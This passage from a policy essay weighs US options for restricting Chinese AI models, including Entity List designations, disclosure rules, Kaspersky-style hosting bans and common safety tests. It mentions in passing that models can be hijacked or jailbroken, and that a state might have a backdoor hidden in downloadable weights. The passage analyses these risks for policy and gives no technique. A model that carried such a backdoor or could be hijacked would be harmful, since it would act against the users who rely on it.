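In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry replied that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and that the accusation reflected "a clear double standard" (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. Mao said the same day that she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The ministry is right that distillation is common, but American developers object to competitors doing it without permission. None of these statements answers CAISI's findings about hijacking or jailbreaks,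 which matter most to someone deciding whether to use a Chinese model.

### From test results to restrictions

The US government has considered several ways to limit Chinese models without settling on one. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, and K3's success revived interest in a ban, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). A ban would help OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawfare repeats one anonymous Axios source's claim that leading American laboratories or their allies were lobbying for one.

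Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any open-weight developer on the list for distillation. Zhipu, which makes GLM, was already on it for other reasons. In November officials were discussing a milder plan to require American companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. That disclosure would mean little to a customer who doesn't know whether Qwen is riskier than the alternatives, and none of CAISI's five reports was about Qwen.

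The former State Department official has proposed a more systematic approach. CAISI would test Chinese models regularly, and NIST would turn the results into voluntary standards that cloud companies and government buyers could adopt. The Commerce Department could then use the legal power it used to ban Kaspersky to stop American firms from hosting certain Chinese models or sending data to Chinese services. It could designate individual developers, as it did with Kaspersky, or restrict a whole category of technology, as it did with Chinese connected vehicles in January 2025.

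The Kaspersky precedent applies much better to Chinese online services than to downloaded models. A company that sends its questions to DeepSeek's servers takes much the same risk as Kaspersky's customers did, since DeepSeek can read the questions and alter the model at any time. If the company runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, DeepSeek receives nothing, and neither it nor the Chinese government can alter the copy or switch it off. The government could still order DeepSeek to tamper with the next version, or could already have had it hide something in this one.

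A ban on hosting would also have limited effects, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Criminals who want a model that doesn't refuse requests would keep their copies, so the ban would mainly bind law-abiding American companies.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei and ZTE equipment in America, which small rural telephone companies kept buying because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later had to pay to remove. The comparison is fair as a warning about dependence, but replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing thousands of radio masts, unless a business has built much of its software around how one model behaves.

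If Chinese jurisdiction alone is enough for a ban, the test results are not strictly necessary. The Commerce Department reasoned this way about Kaspersky, writing that its concern did not depend on how well the products worked. Under that reasoning, GLM-5.2's good hijacking results would not matter, and neither would any future improvement. The proposal is inconsistent on this point. It says that any model that passed the standards, American or foreign, "would be considered safe", but it also offers a legal route for the government to ban that model because of its developer's ties to the Chinese security services.

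Tests could still help the government decide how far a restriction should go. A model that is easy to hijack might be acceptable for summarising public documents but not for reading a company's email. If a model had strong cyber capabilities and weak safeguards, the government would have reason to watch who rents large amounts of computing power to run it. Published results would also make a restriction easier to defend to allies who suspect protectionism, especially if UK AISI had reached the same findings. The former official makes this last argument, which is a good one provided the tests came before the decision and could have changed it.

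The censorship results would be the weakest basis for a ban in the United States. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. A rule against models that repeat Beijing's talking points could face a similar First Amendment objection, while a rule about hijacking or data collection would be easier to defend.

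Speed is another difficulty. Almost three years passed between the Justice Department's request for an investigation of Kaspersky and the ban, while Moonshot released K2 Thinking and K3 less than a year apart. A ban on a particular model would probably come after most users had switched to another model. That is a reason to designate developers or whole categories instead, but a broader restriction depends less on how any one model performed.

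Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring all models, American and Chinese, to pass the same safety tests before they can be sold. The tests would cover cyber security, biological weapons and the loss of human control. This is the only one of these proposals in which the test results would decide which models can be sold, since a Chinese model could pass and an American one could fail. It would also force the government to set a pass mark, which CAISI has never published. The tests would not cover jurisdiction risk, so the government would still need separate rules for services that send data to China. American developers, who now take part in testing voluntarily, would have to accept that a bad result could keep their products off the market.
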